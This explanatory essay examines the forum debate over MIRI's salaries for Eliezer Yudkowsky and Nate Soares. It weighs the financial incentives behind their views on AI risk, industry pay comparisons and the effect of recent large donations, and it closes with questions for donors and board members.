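In December 2025, MIRI posted *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. MIRI was asking for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. In the comments, Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of MIRI's views on AI, said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year to do research and questioned whether he understood modern AI well enough to do it. Bouchard added that the request deserved a lot of scrutiny because the money might otherwise go to some of the world's poorest people.

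The longer exchange began in January 2026 under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), an essay that criticized Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book for offering almost no evidence that AI would kill everyone. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, and a reader, Nick Laing, said he found it hard to trust people with that business model.

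Bouchard replied that the same suspicion would apply to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, they would probably lose their donors and their jobs. They would also struggle to find other work because their experience was not "really transferable to anything else", while people who build AI systems could easily move into safety.

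Bouchard was using this to show how easily anyone can make an accusation, but readers often took it as one. Bouchard later agreed with Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, that there was little reason to think money had shaped Yudkowsky's views.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher and former MIRI intern, made the main defense of the salaries. He wrote that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which works on severe risks from its models, starts at $310,000 to $460,000 and probably gets another $500,000 in equity. METR's salary range for a senior researcher goes up to $450,000, so $600,000 or more seemed reasonable to him for someone with 20 years of experience.

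Kwa first wrote that $235,000 was "not very much money", and later added that he meant by AI industry standards. David T, another commenter, accepted that comparison but wrote that plenty of people with specialist technical skills at profitable companies outside Silicon Valley earn less than MIRI paid its interns. In his view, people on both sides of the AI debate have a financial reason to believe that AI is extremely important, while people with strong views about malaria or factory farming have no comparable incentive.

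### What a change of mind would cost Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's financial incentive not to change his mind is the difference between what he earns now and what he would earn if he did, not the size of his salary. That difference depends on whether MIRI could keep paying him and on what other employers would offer.

MIRI could keep paying him for a while because it had money left from earlier gifts, though it had been spending far more than it took in. MIRI (2024) said that major support in 2020 and 2021 had meant it didn't need to raise money. In December 2025 it expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves, $6 million short of its target of two years' spending.

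Then several large gifts arrived. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists these amounts:

| Donor | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $10.0 million | 61% |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (matching grant) | $1.6 million | 10% |
| About 350 other donors | $1.8 million | 11% |

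MIRI says it has roughly tripled its reserves. That would leave it with around $25 million, or about three years of spending at the $8 million it projected for 2026. MIRI would not immediately run out of money if Yudkowsky changed his mind and donors stopped giving.

Over a longer period, the critics have a better case, because three donors supplied 89% of the new money. Kwa expects that donors would keep giving if Yudkowsky decided extinction was unlikely and moved on to a finer problem in AI alignment. He thinks MIRI might even raise more, because its views would be closer to the mainstream. MIRI was less sure, and wrote in its 2025 appeal that it didn't know how many past funders would support its newer work on communications and governance. Returning donors, 155 of them, gave 62% of what individuals contributed to that fundraiser, so a good number kept giving after the change.

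Yudkowsky made a similar argument from his own history. He wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice and would probably keep his job if he did it a third time. In 2001, he decided that making AI safe might be a serious problem and told MIRI's main financial supporter, who had been funding faster progress on AI. In the early 2020s, he announced that technical research would not be finished in time, and MIRI mostly switched to warning the public.

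The first of these is decent evidence that he will risk his funding for his beliefs. But both times he became more worried, and nobody has tested the critics' question of what would happen if he became less worried.

The timing suggests that the money didn't create Yudkowsky's views. Bouchard dates MIRI's core position to around 2005, and Yudkowsky earned less than $200,000 a year until 2023. The larger salary could still make it harder for him to revise those views, or to say so in public if he did.

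### The gift that people confused with the salary

Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought the salary was so high because a donor had asked for it, so that Yudkowsky would be rich enough to say that AI risk wasn't a big deal and shut MIRI down.

Yudkowsky corrected this on February 2, 2026. He had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, that had gone up in value. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings to feel freer to say what he thought or change his mind, after years of not being paid very much. Dickens then added a correction to his comments. Yudkowsky's account removed the most sympathetic explanation anyone had offered for his salary, and he didn't say how large the gift was or why MIRI pays him what it does.

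A gift is also a better way than a salary to make Yudkowsky independent, because he keeps the gift whatever he says next, while MIRI can stop paying the salary. If the gift was large enough to make him independent, MIRI doesn't need to pay him $600,000 for that purpose. If it was too small, he still has a salary to lose, although he can save part of that salary each year.

### What other employers would pay

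Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI. RobertM, a developer at LessWrong, argued in the thread that Soares could return to that work after a few weeks of study and earn more than he does at MIRI. If that is right, Soares's salary gives him no financial reason to keep predicting disaster.

People disagreed widely about how much Yudkowsky would be worth to an AI company. Bouchard doubted that he could do an entry-level research or engineering job at a leading one. Jan Kulveit valued Yudkowsky's and Soares's experience with AI at over $1 million a year, and thought their endorsement of a company's efforts could be worth billions. Another commenter estimated that the endorsement would be worth $440 million to Meta's superintelligence lab if the lab spends $4.4 billion a year on pay and the endorsement made a tenth of its staff 10% more effective for ten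 years.

None of this helps much in setting a salary. The $440 million would be a benefit to Meta, and Yudkowsky could not collect it as pay, because an endorsement loses most of its value once people know someone bought it.

Barnett's guess is more useful. He thought Yudkowsky could find a job unrelated to AI risk that paid $600,000 a year if he searched "even moderately hard". Barnett has no reason to flatter Yudkowsky, but he was also defending himself against the charge that money shapes people's opinions about AI.

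The book's sales give a rough idea of what Yudkowsky could earn as a writer. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but MIRI's income from book sales and royalties in 2025 was well below his salary. MIRI also says producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in. A job offer would be much better evidence than any of these estimates, but there is no public record of one.

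The complaints that Yudkowsky is overpaid and that his pay biases him both depend largely on what he could earn elsewhere. If that is $600,000, MIRI is not paying him an unusual amount and he would lose little by changing his mind. If it is only $200,000, MIRI is probably paying much more than it needs to, and he could lose about $400,000 a year by changing his mind. Defending the salary by saying he is irreplaceable at MIRI is inconsistent with assuming he could easily get the same pay anywhere.

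### Choosing the right comparison

Under the legal test, a charity's board may compare its salaries with those at for-profit companies, so Kwa's comparison with OpenAI is legitimate. By his figures, a new Preparedness researcher would receive between $810,000 and $960,000, including equity. Yudkowsky's total pay in 2024 was about a quarter to a third less than that. Equity is riskier than salary, so the real difference is probably smaller.

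The comparison with METR is weaker. Nobody in METR's 2024 pay table received more than $275,000, far below the $450,000 that Kwa cites. METR may have raised its pay since then, or few people may reach the top of the range, but its 2024 pay gives little support to a $600,000 salary at a nonprofit. Redwood's chief scientist, whose title is fairly similar to Yudkowsky's, received about half as much as he did.

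A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky's job may no longer be mainly research. His title is head researcher, but in its 2025 appeal MIRI counted him and Soares among the roughly seven full-time members of its communications team. MIRI now does only a little technical alignment research. The closest comparison for someone who mostly writes and gives interviews is probably a senior figure at a think tank or advocacy group, or a successful author. Research salaries at AI companies would be a much better guide to what MIRI should have paid in 2020 than to what it should pay now.

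The same doubt applies to FLI, although the forum argument was mostly about MIRI. Anthony Aguirre runs FLI, a grantmaking and campaigning group, and is also a professor, so the other jobs he could realistically take may be at universities and foundations.

Boards can also compare their salaries with those at other AI safety groups. *Ryan Kidd's quick takes* describes collecting the pay that AI safety and effective altruism groups had disclosed for 2019 to 2023, as part of a pay review at MATS, the training program. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it can become circular. If every board uses the same few returns and sets pay slightly above the middle, pay will rise at all of them without anyone checking whether the work is worth more.

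Nonprofits don't always need to match the companies' pay, because people who believe in a cause will often accept less. RobertM took a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on reducing the risk from AI. The 2011 reviewer expected MIRI's researchers to accept less too, and even suggested that MIRI move somewhere cheaper. But some good candidates have children or debts and can't afford a pay cut.

### Appearances and giving the money away

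A commenter called paul_dfr thought the salary should be judged by how it would sound to people who might otherwise support AI safety, rather than by comparison with AI companies. He believed that $600,000 would sound like a lot to them and that a salary under $250,000 would not. He guessed that the damage to Yudkowsky's credibility outweighed the benefit of making him financially independent.

This is the most practical objection to the salary, because it holds even if he could earn more elsewhere. The salary has not obviously hurt MIRI with donors so far. The December fundraiser was the largest in MIRI's history, although it reached only 57% of its goal, and the $10 million gift came soon after. But large donors probably know the field's salaries well, and MIRI is now trying to persuade politicians and the public, who mostly don't know them.

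Vasco Grilo argued that someone as worried as Yudkowsky should give away practically everything he earns above Soares's salary. Dickens objected that this would be unfair to the donor who had asked for the high salary, but the objection no longer applied once it turned out that the gift and the salary were separate. Yudkowsky may already donate a lot, but a Form 990 would not show it because it does not record what employees do with their pay. He could also achieve the same thing as donating by accepting a lower salary from MIRI.

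The two men's total pay differed by about $365,000 in 2024. That would cover roughly a third to three-fifths of the $600,000 to $1 million in new staff costs that MIRI was planning for 2026. In December 2025, MIRI was still unsure, partly for lack of money, whether it could hire one or two new communications staff or many more. The trade-off between pay and hiring is less pressing after the new gifts.

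### Questions for donors and board members

Most of these disagreements depend on facts that a board should already have, and a donor considering a large gift can reasonably ask for them.

- Which jobs and employers did the board compare, and where in the range did it place this person? "Industry data" is not a sufficient answer. The comparison should match what the leader does most weeks, whatever the title is.
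- Has the leader had other job offers, or has anyone of similar standing left recently, and for what pay?
- What would happen to the leader's job and pay if they publicly changed their mind about the organization's main claim? An agreed severance payment might protect their independence more cheaply than a high salary.
- How much of the budget comes from the three largest donors? Has any of them set conditions on who works there or what they earn?
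- Does the board know about large personal gifts to the leader from people who also fund the organization? Such gifts may be perfectly proper, but board members should take them into account when they set pay.
- Does the organization have a written salary policy, such as a fixed discount from industry pay, and does it apply to the founders too?
- What has the leader's work achieved, and who other than the leader judged it? In the fundraiser thread, a MIRI employee said that MIRI doesn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget, because it wants the freedom to try unusual projects. A board can allow that freedom and still keep a private record of which projects worked.
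- If a journalist asked tomorrow why the salary is this high, what would the organization say? MIRI could have prevented much of the confusion in the 2026 thread with a paragraph on its website.
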